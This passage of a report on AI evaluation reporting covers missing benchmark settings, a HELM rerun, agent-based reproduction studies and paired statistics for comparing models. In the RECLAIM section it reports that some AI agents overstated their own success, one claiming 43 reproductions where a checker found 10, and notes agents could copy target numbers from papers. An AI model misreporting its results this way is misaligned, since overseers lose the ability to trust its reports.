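| Reproducibility | Does the record have the basic settings for a rerun? | Flags a result that lacks a temperature or output limit (for agents, also the harness, plan or run limits) |
| Completeness | How well documented is the benchmark? | Averages 28 fields |
| Provenance | Who reported the score? | Shows whether the source is the developer or someone else, and lists risks linked to the benchmark |
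| Comparability | Do different reports of a result agree? | Flags gaps above a fixed threshold |

For completeness, each field f of benchmark b gets a score s(f, b) between 0 and 1. A field with four parts, two of them filled in, gets 0.5. The benchmark's completeness is the plain average:

C(b) = (1/28) × the sum of s(f, b) over the 28 fields

Every field has the same weight, so a link to a plan published before the test counts as much as the score itself. Information about contamination does not count, because the site stores it only in free-text notes on limitations. Reuel and colleagues say their most important near-term addition would be a structured field for this information.

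The site's research view lists the missing settings by name. Its summary view, meant for regulators and other non-specialists, presents the same information in sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

Reuel and colleagues do not award letter grades, set a pass mark or rank developers by completeness. They want to make reporting choices visible without enforcing a standard, and they worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation. This is a good reason not to grade, since a poorly designed test can still be thoroughly documented. But a percentage is easy to treat as a grade, and journalists or buyers could still sort benchmarks by it.

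### How much is missing

Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one of the basic settings. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every combination from an agent test lacked both the agent's plan and the limits on its run.

The gaps affect well-known models and benchmarks too. Of 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5, 202 lacked a basic setting, as did 98% of the 5,079 results on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

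The benchmarks' own documentation was also sparse, with a median completeness of 10.7% across 635 benchmarks. It always included a score and a score type, but never a link to a plan published in advance or a note on whether anyone still maintained the benchmark.

Developers' own reports looked the least complete. In 180 cases, the developer and an outside evaluator had both reported results for the same model and benchmark. On average, the outside evaluators' reports filled 16.6% of the basic fields, and the developers' reports filled 0.0%.

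EEE's average fill rate for temperature is 23%, compared with about 6% of the combinations in Evaluation Cards. These rates aren't directly comparable, because EEE's average gives every source format equal weight, whereas Evaluation Cards counts every combination equally, so the largest sources dominate. Even in EEE's average, only 3% of results give the model's number of parameters and 3% its licence.

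### Whether the blanks are real

These figures measure what reached the databases, which may be less than evaluators published. The EvalEval Coalition's *What Evaluation Cards is built on* describes EEE's results as extracted from papers, model cards and leaderboards. If a paper gives the temperature in an appendix but the import collects only the results table, the record will leave the temperature blank even though it was published.

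Reuel and colleagues print a record in which this seems to have happened. It covers HELM results for GPT-4o and was taken from a leaderboard's summary file. The harness version and hosting platform are "unknown", and the entry for MMLU-Pro has no decoding settings. Those settings were missing from the summary file, but HELM also publishes the files from its runs, and the converter that Batzner and colleagues wrote can read the temperature and output limit from them.

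Reuel and colleagues, however, describe the gaps in general as properties of the public record that would persist on any platform that used the same sources. That is true of a platform that used the same summary file, but one that read HELM's run files would fill in some of the blanks. In their limitations section, they acknowledge that EEE is not a full census and that the results it lacks probably differ from those it has. This acknowledgement does not cover details lost from the results that EEE includes.

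The researchers checked another part of their system by hand, using samples of 200 names each of models, benchmarks and metrics. The software had correctly identified 98.3% of the models, 86.7% of the metrics and 77.4% of the benchmarks. Someone could check the blanks the same way by drawing 100 records without a temperature and reading the original sources. The estimated share of sources that do give a temperature would have a standard error of at most five percentage points, precise enough to show whether the import is a minor or a major cause of the blanks.

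Until someone does this, the best check is the audit by Pattnayak and Bhatia, who read papers directly and found no randomness controls in 75% of them. Their category covers different settings and their sample of papers is different, so their figure can't be used to correct the 93.9%. But it shows that a large reporting gap remains even in an audit that didn't rely on imported records.

The comparison between developers and outsiders is weaker evidence. If each of the 180 cases has one first-party report, there are 360 basic fields, and filling just one would have raised the average to 0.3%, so an average of 0.0% means that none of the reports had either setting. Developers may really have left out both settings every time. But first-party scores probably tend to come from announcements and model cards, and third-party scores more often from structured logs, so a difference in how the scores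 were imported could produce the same result. Reading the developers' reports would settle the question.

The median of 10.7% depends mainly on how many benchmarks have a card, which is a summary from Auto-BenchmarkCards. Only 211 of the 635 have a matching card, and hardly any of the 28 fields can be filled for the rest. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card average 93% and those without one average 11%. The median equals three fields out of 28, which is typical of a benchmark without a card. Such a benchmark may have a detailed paper that nobody has yet summarised, or a wrongly identified name may have prevented a match.

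The EvalEval Coalition has since changed the check, and its newer figures are lower. By November 2026, its *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reported that 78% of 134,652 combinations had at least one undisclosed setup item. Output length was missing from 77% and decoding settings from 76%. The new check covers more items, but it skips those that don't apply and accepts any one of several fields as disclosure, so a record that gives top-p but no temperature now passes the decoding item. The collection also grew. Given these changes, the fall from 96.5% does not show that evaluators became more open.

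The published definition counts a field as disclosed if it is "populated", but does not specify whether "unknown" qualifies. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Evaluation Researchers*, a guide on the same website, still puts the share of scores with complete documentation at about 3%, which fits the old check but not the new one. Anyone who cites these figures should give the date and the definition.

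### Good reasons to withhold information

The ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is a post from the government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute. It recommends openness by default, with exceptions for three kinds of material:

| Material | Risk of publishing it | What to publish instead |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers about weapons or cyberattacks | They could help someone cause harm | How the team made and checked the dataset, its general properties and possibly synthetic examples |
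| Methods that got past a model's safeguards | Others could copy them | A general description that does not reveal the methods |
| Test questions | Developers could train models on them | Part of the dataset, with the rest kept private |

Evaluators can also give different readers different amounts of detail. The public might get a general description, while a government institute gets the sensitive data under controls and the developer gets enough detail to fix the weaknesses. A record could state who has access and how to apply next to the reason for withholding.

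Keeping some test questions private can also help detect whether a model trained on the public ones. It may have done so if it scores much higher on them than on comparable private questions. ISED Canada considers independent organisations well suited to holding the private part. The size of that part is still debated. The post concludes that only withholding a large proportion would substantially reduce the risk, because developers can generate new training questions that resemble the published ones.

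The post's exceptions do not include commercial secrecy, but the MRD template allows for it, giving a non-disclosure agreement as an example. A company may want to protect its system prompt, its scaffold or the price it pays for computing. Under the post, evaluators should disclose the model version, the temperature and the prompts, so keeping a system prompt secret could be acceptable under the template but not under the post. Publishing a hash of the prompt is a partial compromise.

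None of these reasons can explain most of the blanks in EEE. A dangerous test question may need to stay secret, but the temperature and output limit used with it reveal neither dangerous information nor the test items, and they are rarely valuable trade secrets. An evaluator who withholds the questions can still publish nearly all the settings.

### Incentives to leave fields blank

Much of the missing information was probably left out because documenting it takes work. Reuel and colleagues note that checklists completed by hand duplicate what teams already write in model cards, and that developers have not widely adopted this kind of documentation. Automatic logging removes most of this work for new tests.

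Recording what is missing or withheld doesn't remove the incentive to hide unflattering details. If a developer allowed its own model ten times as many reasoning tokens as a competitor's, publishing both limits would weaken its claim to be ahead. Leaving them blank would attract less attention, especially when most other records have blanks too. Batzner and colleagues expect that some laboratories and leaderboard operators will continue to omit settings, particularly for proprietary systems.

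A form that asks for the status of each gap could encourage evaluators to enter "unknown" for settings they chose to withhold, if entering "withheld" draws more criticism. Database maintainers could reduce this problem by rejecting "unknown" in records of new tests for any setting that the evaluator can look up. Readers can likewise treat an unexplained blank in a new first-party record as information that the developer chose not to give.

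### Evaluations that nobody reports

The omissions described so far are gaps in existing records. A developer can also run an evaluation, dislike the result and publish nothing. Readers can't detect this from any field in the published records, because each record describes only its own test. In its guide for researchers, the coalition acknowledges that undisclosed evaluations are "absent by definition" from Evaluation Cards.

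Selective reporting can distort a score even if every published detail is correct. Suppose a developer runs the same test five times, and the scores are normally distributed around the model's true mean with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the five will on average be about 2.3 points above that mean. With ten runs, the best will be about 3.1 points above it. The developer could publish only the best run, with its full settings and every item-level result, and readers could not tell that other runs had been left out. Choosing among different prompts or scaffolds can produce larger gains, because those choices change the score by more than chance does.

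Developers can also choose which benchmarks to report. When a developer reports no result for a safety benchmark, readers usually can't tell whether it got a bad result, never ran the test, or ran it but had no time to write it up. The EvalEval Coalition is therefore only partly right to regard this silence as information in itself. In its advice to policymakers, the coalition is more cautious and warns that the absence of a result is not evidence of safety. A missing result is more informative when the developer reported the same benchmark for its previous model, or when its competitors all report it.

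Results from other evaluators would help, but they are scarce. Of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark that Reuel and colleagues examined, 98.2% had a report from only one party. That party was the developer for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. These percentages cover only published results, so they don't measure how often developers withhold safety results.

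The most direct remedy is to publish a plan before testing begins. If a developer lists the benchmarks, the number of runs and the rule for choosing the final score, readers can compare the plan with the results and ask about anything missing. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to such a plan, the only field that no benchmark has filled in. A plan works only if someone else holds a dated copy, and even then a developer can run private tests before writing it. An outside evaluator that chooses the tests and publishes every result gives stronger protection, provided the developer can't veto publication.

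## Testing whether a record is enough to rerun an evaluation

A record with every field filled in can still lack something that a rerun needs, and the surest way to find out is to attempt the rerun. Batzner and colleagues did this with HELM results. Other researchers have since asked AI agents to rebuild evaluations, or whole experiments, from a written description.

### The 2026 rerun of HELM results

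Stanford CRFM says users can reproduce its published results with the HELM software. Batzner and colleagues tried this with Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B v1.3 and Falcon-7B, three open models with about seven billion parameters each. They ran each model on 14 HELM benchmarks that use a single prompt and response, and compared the 42 results with the published ones.

They converted both sets of files to EEE's format and matched the items by content hash. They then checked whether the published and new scores for each matched item were equal. Because the test compares scores rather than text, two different wrong answers count as agreement.

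Both runs used the same questions in 39 of the 42 comparisons, which does not show that their scores agreed. The three mismatches all came from one benchmark, Entity-Matching.

### Entity-Matching

In Entity-Matching, the product-listing test, all 1,000 row numbers matched but none of the items did. HELM merges product data into a table of candidate pairs, uses a fixed random seed to draw 1,000 rows, and numbers the items by position. The seed determines which rows HELM draws, but not which product pairs are in those rows.

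HELM merges the tables with the pandas library. According to pandas' *What's new in 2.2.0 (January 19, 2024)* (2024), some merges had not followed the documented row order, and this version corrected them. The notes give an example in which a table with the keys 1, 2 and 1 is merged with a table that has the keys 1 and 2:

| Row of the merged table | Before the update | After it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
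| Second | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 1 |

A program that always draws the second row gets a different key after the update.

Batzner and colleagues do not name the pandas release that changed the order. It was probably 2.2.0, which falls between the two versions they tested, 2.0.3 and 2.3.3. Their two test environments also had different versions of NumPy, a numerical library, so the test alone does not show that pandas caused the change.

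Stanford CRFM's rerun instructions give the configuration file, the number of trials and the number of items for each leaderboard, but no package versions. Someone could follow them exactly and still test a model on different questions.

### SyntheticReasoning-Natural

The largest disagreement among the 39 matched comparisons was for Pythia on SyntheticReasoning-Natural, which tests reasoning from facts and rules written in ordinary English. Pythia's original outputs began with a new line, and the software cut them off there, so the published outputs were empty and scored zero.

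HELM sets the temperature to zero for this benchmark and requests one output of at most 20 tokens, so random sampling does not explain the difference. But the two runs used different software to serve the model. The original settings did not name a hosting service, and HELM version 0.3.0 apparently sent requests to the company Together AI by default when none was named. The rerun used Hugging Face's transformers library on local hardware. Batzner and colleagues do not explain why only the hosted model's outputs began with a new line.

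The published zero therefore reflected how HELM handled the output rather than Pythia's reasoning ability. Readers could have seen that something was wrong, even without knowing the cause, if the original record had included a count of empty outputs.

### WikiFact

WikiFact, the factual-knowledge test, uses a temperature of 1.0, so two correct runs should give different results on some items. The published and new scores agreed on 92.2% of comparisons for Pythia, 92.0% for Vicuna and 92.7% for Falcon.

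To judge whether 92% is reasonable, suppose that a model has a probability p of getting an item right in any one run, and that the runs are independent. The scores agree if both runs are right, with probability p², or if both are wrong, with probability (1−p)². The expected agreement is therefore

p² + (1−p)²

Setting this equal to 0.92 gives p² − p + 0.04 = 0, so p = (1 − √0.84)/2, or about 0.04. The other solution, about 0.96, is implausibly high for such small models. If all items were equally hard, each model would get about 4% of them right.

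Real items vary in difficulty, and this raises the agreement. Batzner and colleagues show that the average over all items is

p̄² + (1−p̄)² + 2Var(p)

where p̄ is the average probability of a right answer and Var(p) is its variance across items. As an invented example, suppose a model always gets 20% of the items right, gets another 16% right half the time, and never gets the remaining 64%. Two runs would disagree on half of the 16%, so they would agree on 92% of all items. But the model's average score would be 28%, not 4%.

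The formula shows only that random sampling could explain the disagreement, because almost any agreement above 50% fits some value of p. A stronger test would be to repeat the local run and check whether the two local runs agree with each other about as often as they agree with the published one.

For that test, both runs should also store the same number of outputs per item. Here, HELM's published files have one and the rerun's have five. Suppose that all items are equally hard and that a metric counts an item as right if any stored output is right. Agreement of 92% would then correspond to a success rate of about 1.4% with one output and 6.8% with five. Items that only the rerun got right would outnumber those that only the published run got right by about five to one. If both runs had stored five outputs, the two groups should be about the same size. Anyone with the item-level files can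 count the items in each group.

The same formula shows how an evaluator could have missed the Entity-Matching failure. Suppose a model got 90% of the product pairs right in both samples, and the evaluator matched the results by row number. The scores would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) even though the matched rows held unrelated questions, and the evaluator could easily mistake this for a slightly noisy rerun.

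### Disagreements that remain unexplained

Several other comparisons did not fully agree, even though the items matched, the outputs contained text and the settings did not call for random sampling. In spot checks, most answers were the same. The real changes were mostly in Pythia's results.

Batzner and colleagues suspect the serving software, but they could not separate its effect from the effects of differences in the model files, quantisation, numerical precision, tokenizer or GPU code.

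The table shows how far the EEE records got them with each problem:

| Problem | What the EEE records showed | What else the team needed |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-Matching | The same row numbers but no hashes in common | HELM's source code and a rebuilt copy of the old software environment |
| SyntheticReasoning-Natural | Empty published outputs | HELM's detailed files, and its old source code or logs to identify the host |
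| WikiFact | A temperature of 1.0 and five requested outputs | HELM's run files, to see how many outputs it had stored |
| Remaining disagreements | Different answers to the same questions | Unknown |

The records made it clear that something had changed, but often not why. A list of package versions and the name of the hosting service would have given the team its main clues to the first two problems, and an evaluator can easily log both.

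HELM was also a favourable case, because its code is public and anyone can download these three models. The study covered only single responses, so it does not show how closely a rerun of an agent test with hundreds of steps could match the original.

### Rescoring the original outputs

Recalculating a score from stored outputs is much easier than generating the outputs again. *SlopBench* (2026), a test of repetitive AI writing, published the models' outputs and the scoring program. Running the program on those outputs reproduces the automatic scores exactly. Nobody can regenerate the outputs exactly, because *SlopBench* did not save a full list of run settings or fix the software versions. It plans to record generation dates, provider settings and failed calls in future.

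The stored files also show where outputs are missing. GPT-5.6 Luna lacks 77 of its 270 outputs in the workplace-chat category. When the developers rescored all 18 models on only the scenarios every model had completed, seven models in the middle of the ranking changed places.

A different check tests whether the written scoring rules are clear enough to reproduce the scores. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026) introduces a benchmark based on decisions of Germany's constitutional court. Its developers gave an AI agent the models' predictions, the judge's decisions, the correct labels and the parts of the paper that define the metrics. The agent had no internet access and could not see the original scoring code or the reported results. It wrote its own scoring program and matched all 208 published figures exactly.

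This is good evidence that the description of the scoring was complete. It leaves open whether someone could generate the same predictions again.

### Croissant Tasks

Croissant Tasks is a format for describing an evaluation in enough detail for someone to write new code for it. Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) designed it for testing a claim with new code instead of rerunning the original code, which often depends on software that soon becomes obsolete.

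The format extends Croissant, an existing standard for describing datasets. It divides an evaluation into a problem and a solution. The problem file contains what the benchmark's creators provide, such as the questions, and placeholders for what others have to supply. A solution file refers to the problem and fills in the placeholders. These shortened entries follow the paper's MMLU example:

```json
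[
  {
    "@type": "cr:TaskProblem",
    "@id": "ex:mmlu_problem",
    "cr:input": {"@type": "sc:Dataset", "sc:name": "MMLU"},
    "cr:output": {"@type": "cr:OutputSpec"},
    "cr:evaluation": {"@type": "cr:EvaluationSpec", "cr:expectedMetric": ["Accuracy"]}
  },
  {
    "@type": "cr:TaskSolution",
    "sc:isBasedOn": {"@id": "ex:mmlu_problem"},
    "cr:implementation": {"sc:name": "OpenAI GPT API - Small"},
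    "cr:evaluation": {
      "cr:evaluationResults": [{"cr:metric": "Accuracy", "cr:value": "25.9"}]
    }
  }
]
```

The full problem file also requires each answer to be a single letter from A to D. Software can check whether a solution supplies everything the problem requires. Many teams can submit solutions to the same problem file, whereas with separate EEE records each team would have to describe the benchmark again. A benchmark can also contain subtasks, such as MMLU's humanities questions, each with its own inputs and results.

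The division is flexible. In a speed test, for example, the problem file could provide the model and leave the computer as a placeholder. Decoding settings and the software environment go in the `cr:execution` field. But someone can follow the format without describing the prompt or the scoring rule precisely.

### Agents rebuild five benchmarks

Benjelloun and colleagues tested the format on five benchmark papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. First, an agent read each paper and wrote a Croissant Tasks file. On the first attempt, the files covered an average of 97.4% of the required fields. Coverage was 100% for every paper except CoRe, a test of reasoning about code, where it was 87%. The agent had missed CoRe's temperature, output limit and number of retries, which appear within four sentences on page 30 of the 55-page paper.

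Agents then wrote code for one of the published results from each paper, working either from the task file or from the paper itself. Human experts checked how many of the metrics they had implemented correctly:

| Benchmark | Subject | From the task file | From the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbsenceBench | Noticing missing text | 100% | 100% |
| CoRe | Reasoning about code | 100% | 100% |
| MedSG-Bench | Finding regions in medical images | 100% | 100% |
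| NOVA | Rare conditions in brain scans | 85.7% | 50% |
| SAGE-Eval | Applying safety facts | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 97.1% | 90% |

The advantage of the task files comes entirely from NOVA, so this is weak evidence that they work better than papers. The NOVA figure of 85.7%, or 12 of 14 metrics, is also uncertain because the paper's appendix describes three metrics as wrong, which would leave 11.

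The researchers also helped the agents, reportedly with at most three guiding prompts per benchmark, and some of these prompts supplied information missing from the benchmark's paper. A task file written from an incomplete paper would lack the same information. For example, the MedSG-Bench paper does not give its decoding settings, so the researchers took them from the original evaluation code. The SAGE-Eval paper omits the solved examples in the judge's prompt, which are available only in the project's code repository.

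A correctly implemented metric does not guarantee a similar score. The experts accepted the implementations behind all of these results:

| Result | Published | From the task file | From the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbsenceBench, lines missing from code changes (F1) | 40.0 | 23.4 | 44.7 |
| CoRe (F1) | 92.5 | 94.6 | 80.2 |
| MedSG-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-72B (overlap with the correct region) | 26.5 | 14.4 | 28.1 |
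| NOVA, image description (binary F1) | 5.3 | 87.3 | 89.1 |
| SAGE-Eval (safety score) | 30.8 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that it finds.

On AbsenceBench, the gap between the two rebuilt versions came mostly from the prompt. The paper includes a prompt that tells the model to look only at the changed lines of code. The agent with the task file wrote a more general prompt. With that prompt, the model listed an average of 26 missing lines per question, compared with 13 with the paper's prompt. The correct answer averages fewer than four missing lines.

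On CoRe, the agent that had missed the output limit came closer to the published score. The other agent applied the paper's limit of 2,048 tokens to Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose hidden reasoning counts towards the limit, and 15 of the model's 489 responses were invalid. Benjelloun and colleagues think the model reached the limit before it could answer, and they attribute most of the gap between this agent's score and the published one to the invalid responses. That seems surprising when only 3% of the responses were invalid, unless they weigh heavily in the F1 score.

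The scores also depended on how the researchers ran the code. In the first full run of AbsenceBench, the model stopped following instructions on long inputs. The researchers then processed 80 questions at a time and checked that none were missing or out of order. The overall F1 score rose from 58.6 to 91.6 with the task file and from 71.3 to 96.1 with the paper, although neither description had changed.

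Some differences were unavoidable. The model behind the published AbsenceBench score was no longer available, so the researchers used a newer one, and they also used a newer model for NOVA. To save money, they ran only part of some benchmarks. For CoRe, for example, they compared a result on 489 questions with a published result on 1,584. The researchers therefore present the experiment as a feasibility test. It shows that agents can turn a specification into working code, but not that the code will reproduce the original score.

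### RECLAIM

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *RECLAIM*, asking four AI agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The papers cover machine learning in general, so many of the tasks involved training a model as well as evaluating one.

The researchers chose each result in advance, along with the required accuracy and a limit on GPU time. One result was a test accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. An agent received the paper, any files its authors had released and the target result, but had to work out the experimental settings itself. A separate model checked the logs and outputs, because the agent could have copied the number from the paper.

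Success depended strongly on what the papers' authors had released:

| Released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| Data but no code | 33 | 15% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest success rate in the first two groups, and Muse Spark 1.2 had the highest in the third. Across all agents and papers, 73 of 400 attempts succeeded.

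These figures do not isolate the effect of releasing code, because the papers without code may be harder to reproduce for other reasons. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the difference between the first and third groups is statistically significant, but the difference between the first and second is not.

Even with all the files, every agent failed on most papers. For seven of the 100 papers, a setting in the released model description or configuration file differed from the one in the paper, so an agent could follow one source faithfully and still miss the published result.

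Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing time limit on average, so most did not fail for lack of time. The agents' most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write a new version of a method without checking any part of it against the paper's figures. In another 76 attempts, the agent ran a faithful experiment but missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the agent, normal random variation or different hardware was responsible, because no human repeated these experiments on the same computers.

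The agents' own reports overstated success in some cases and understated it in others. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, but the checking model counted only 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19, and the checking model counted 27. The checking model also makes mistakes, although it agreed fairly well with human graders.

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money, and each agent had only one attempt per paper. The low success rates therefore don't show the most that AI can do, and stronger agents would probably do better.

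### Do capable agents reduce the need for records?

Agents reduce the need for some details. If an agent can write a working test from a clear description, readers depend less on the original code and the old software it needs. An agent could also do much of the investigation in the HELM rerun, such as rebuilding old environments and trying different versions of pandas until one reproduces the published questions.

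But a more capable agent can't recover a fact that nobody recorded. It may write a sensible prompt for AbsenceBench, but the score depends on the prompt that the evaluator used. The same is true of the solved examples in a judge's prompt or the service that hosted a model.

Guessing the settings also becomes riskier when an agent can do it quickly. The agent could try hundreds of combinations until one gives the published percentage, and that combination could still be wrong, because many different settings can lead to the same overall score. Far fewer would reproduce the score on every one of 1,000 items, so item-level results become more valuable as agents improve.

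Agents also need something to check their work against. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes a project that moves existing agent benchmarks to a common harness. Its developers run the old and new versions under the same conditions and accept the new one only if the average scores agree within the margin of error. They report that published code is often not enough to reproduce published results. They found that some official solutions fail the benchmark's own tests, and that some leaderboard scores came from software that differs from the public version.

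A written description alone is a weaker guide. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) had four coding agents write tests to check whether a program follows a specification written in ordinary language. No agent wrote faithful tests for more than 63% of the 291 tasks, and some tests demanded more than the specification did. The agents included Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, so strong models have this difficulty too.

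On balance, capable agents make detailed records more useful. Few people had time to rerun someone else's evaluation, so a careful record might go unused. An agent can now make a first attempt with little human effort, and a more detailed record leaves it less to guess.

Evaluators can use agents to test their records before publishing them. They can give an agent the record and the data in a clean environment, without the original code, and ask it to rebuild the list of questions, rescore the stored outputs and rerun a small sample. If the hashes or scores do not match, or the agent has to ask for a setting, evaluators can correct the record while the logs still exist.

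## Deciding whether two records support a like-for-like comparison

A reader with two evaluation records can usually tell whether they support a comparison without rerunning either test. The check has eight steps:

1. State the claim, including whether it compares models or whole systems.
2. Match the items by content hash.
3. Keep only the items in the common time slice.
4. Remove items that overlap with either model's training data.
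5. Compare the settings, and mark each difference as intended, harmless, confounding or unknown.
6. Check that both evaluators used the same scoring rule.
7. Estimate the uncertainty in the difference between the scores.
8. Decide whether the claim is supported, unsupported or undetermined.

Readers should choose the time slice and the overlap rule before they look at the scores, because someone who tries several dates and thresholds can often find a combination that puts a favoured model ahead.

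### Stating the claim

Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, tested 13 models on 413 legal research questions, with and without search tools. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with tools, at 42.9%, but scored only 8.7% without them. GPT-5.4-mini scored lowest with tools, at 12.6%. GPT-5.4-mini with tools therefore did better than Opus 4.8 without them, but this is a comparison of two systems and does not show that GPT-5.4-mini is the better model.

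A difference in tools or scaffold is part of what the reader wants to compare if the claim is about systems, but it is a confounder if the claim is about models, because it could explain the gap in scores. In the invented example, the customer would run either model in the same software, so the claim is about models, namely that X answers more questions of this kind correctly than Y.

### Choosing the items

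The reader joins the two item-level files by content hash and counts the items that don't match. If few match, the evaluators may have hashed different text, which the reader can fix by recalculating both sets of hashes from the questions alone. The HELM rerun showed that matching items by row number instead is not safe.

In the invented example, all 500 questions match. Keeping only the common time slice and removing the flagged questions leaves 288. X got 189 of these right and Y got 196, so X trails by 2.4 percentage points.

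### Marking the differences in settings

| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Part of what the claim compares | The model, or the scaffold in a claim about systems |
| Harmless | Too small an effect to change the conclusion | Prefix caching, if the gap is large |
| Confounding | Could produce or hide the gap | A repetition penalty for only one model |
| Unknown | At least one record omits the setting | A missing output limit |

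Whether a difference between two records is harmless depends on the size of the gap between their scores. In Verma's tests, switching off prefix caching changed average accuracy by less than a point. That hardly matters if one model leads by 15 points, but it might if the lead is one point. Readers also need evidence from similar models and tests, because a setting that barely affects multiple-choice answers can ruin long calculations.

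An unknown setting doesn't always prevent a conclusion. Suppose that X's and Y's records list the same prompts, harness and decoding settings, but Y's record omits the cost, the package versions and the overlap with its training data. The cost doesn't affect the answers. The package versions could, but the matching hashes show that they didn't change the questions.

The overlap is more serious because Y may have seen some of the 288 questions in training. X would have a statistically significant lead only if overlap accounted for about 20 or more of Y's right answers. All the questions appeared after Y's training cutoff, and the overlap that Developer X found added only about three right answers to X's score. The customer can reasonably continue with the comparison, but should report the assumption that overlap did not raise Y's score by that much.

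### Checking the scoring rule

Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to prompt models differently, but rarely to score them differently. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, recommends using the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders in every comparison.

The choice of metric can change which model ranks higher, even when one team grades everything. Drozdov and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it meets every requirement and its citations are correct. On this measure, Opus 4.8 leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 4.4 points. On their partial-credit score, Opus trails by 0.2 points.

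If both records include the models' outputs, the reader can rescore those outputs with the same scoring rule. If the records have only scores and the scoring rules differ, the comparison has to stop at this step.

### Estimating the uncertainty

Matching the items also makes the statistics more precise. The 288 questions in the invented example divide as follows:

| | Y right | Y wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
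| X right | 164 | 25 | 189 |
| X wrong | 32 | 67 | 99 |
| Total | 196 | 92 | 288 |

The models differ on only 57 of the 288 questions. X alone is right on 25 of them and Y alone on 32. On the other 231, both models are right or both are wrong, so those questions don't affect the difference between their scores.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the difference between two models with its own standard error. To calculate it, the reader gives each question +1 if only X is right, −1 if only Y is right and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation of these values divided by the square root of the number of questions. With n questions, b of them right only for X and c right only for Y, this is approximately

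paired standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here it is √(57 − 49/288) / 288, or about 2.6 points. Without item-level results, the reader would have to treat the two scores as independent:

unpaired standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

where p and q are the two scores as fractions. This gives about 3.9 points. The paired figure is smaller because the models tend to find the same questions hard, and the luck of getting an easy or hard set affects both.

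The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With the paired standard error, it runs from X trailing by 7.6 points to X leading by 2.7, so the records don't support either ranking.

The same two scores could have led to a different conclusion. If Y had correctly answered every question that X did, plus seven more, the paired standard error would have been only 0.9 points and Y's lead would have been significant. If the models had shared as few right answers as possible, the standard error would have been 4.8 points. A reader can't tell which case applies from two percentages, even with an error bar on each. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes a similar point about leaderboards, that one error bar per model generally can't settle every comparison.

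If X and Y kept disagreeing at the same rate, an observed 2.4-point gap would become statistically significant at about 1,300 questions. A test would need about 2,600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size.

Opus 4.8 leads *Legal Research Bench*, 2.9 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on 413 questions. Each score has a standard error of 2.4. Treating the scores as independent gives the gap a standard error of 3.4, which is larger than the gap itself. By the same method, only two of the 12 gaps between models next to each other in the ranking reach about two standard errors.

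### When the simple formula is too optimistic

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but several questions may concern the same passage or legal case. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so they provide less information than unrelated questions would. In simulations of tests with such groups, Mandujano Reyes (2026), *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, found that allowing for the groups raised the standard error of a model's score by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.1. The record therefore needs to show which questions share a passage or case.

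Comparing many models makes it more likely that some pairs will look different by chance. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equally good models, testing all six pairs at the usual 5% level produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of pairs, reduced this to about 4%.

Mandujano Reyes also compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five of the 15 model pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did afterwards. Pairing the questions reduced the standard error from about 1.6 to 1.3 points but left the number of significant differences at five, so pairing doesn't always change the conclusion.

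A single run does not show how much a model's answers vary. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing models from item-level tables, random sampling can make one model's scores differ between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. If the records include several attempts per question, the reader should average them for each question before calculating the paired difference, because counting every attempt as a new question would make the result look too certain.

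### The verdict on X and Y

| Verdict | When to give it |
|---|---|
| Supported | The confidence interval favours the claim, and no confounding or unknown difference could plausibly overturn it |
| Unsupported | The confidence interval includes zero or favours the other model, or a known confounder could explain the gap |
| Undetermined | Missing information could change the conclusion |

The records described above don't support a claim that either model is better. They also don't show that the models are equally good, since Y could be more than seven points ahead. But they are evidence against X leading by as much as the four points in the original announcements, because the interval for X's lead ends at 2.7 points. Price, speed or a test on the customer's own work would be a better basis for choosing between the models.

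Suppose Y's record omits the output limit. The laboratory may have set it too low, so Y ran out of tokens before finishing some answers. If Y would otherwise have got about ten more of the 288 questions right (3.5%), its true lead would be more than two standard errors. In Verma's GSM8K test, even a limit of 512 tokens cut off nearly that share of the outputs, so a problem of this size is quite possible. Y may instead have had a much higher limit than X, in which case its score overstates its performance relative to X.

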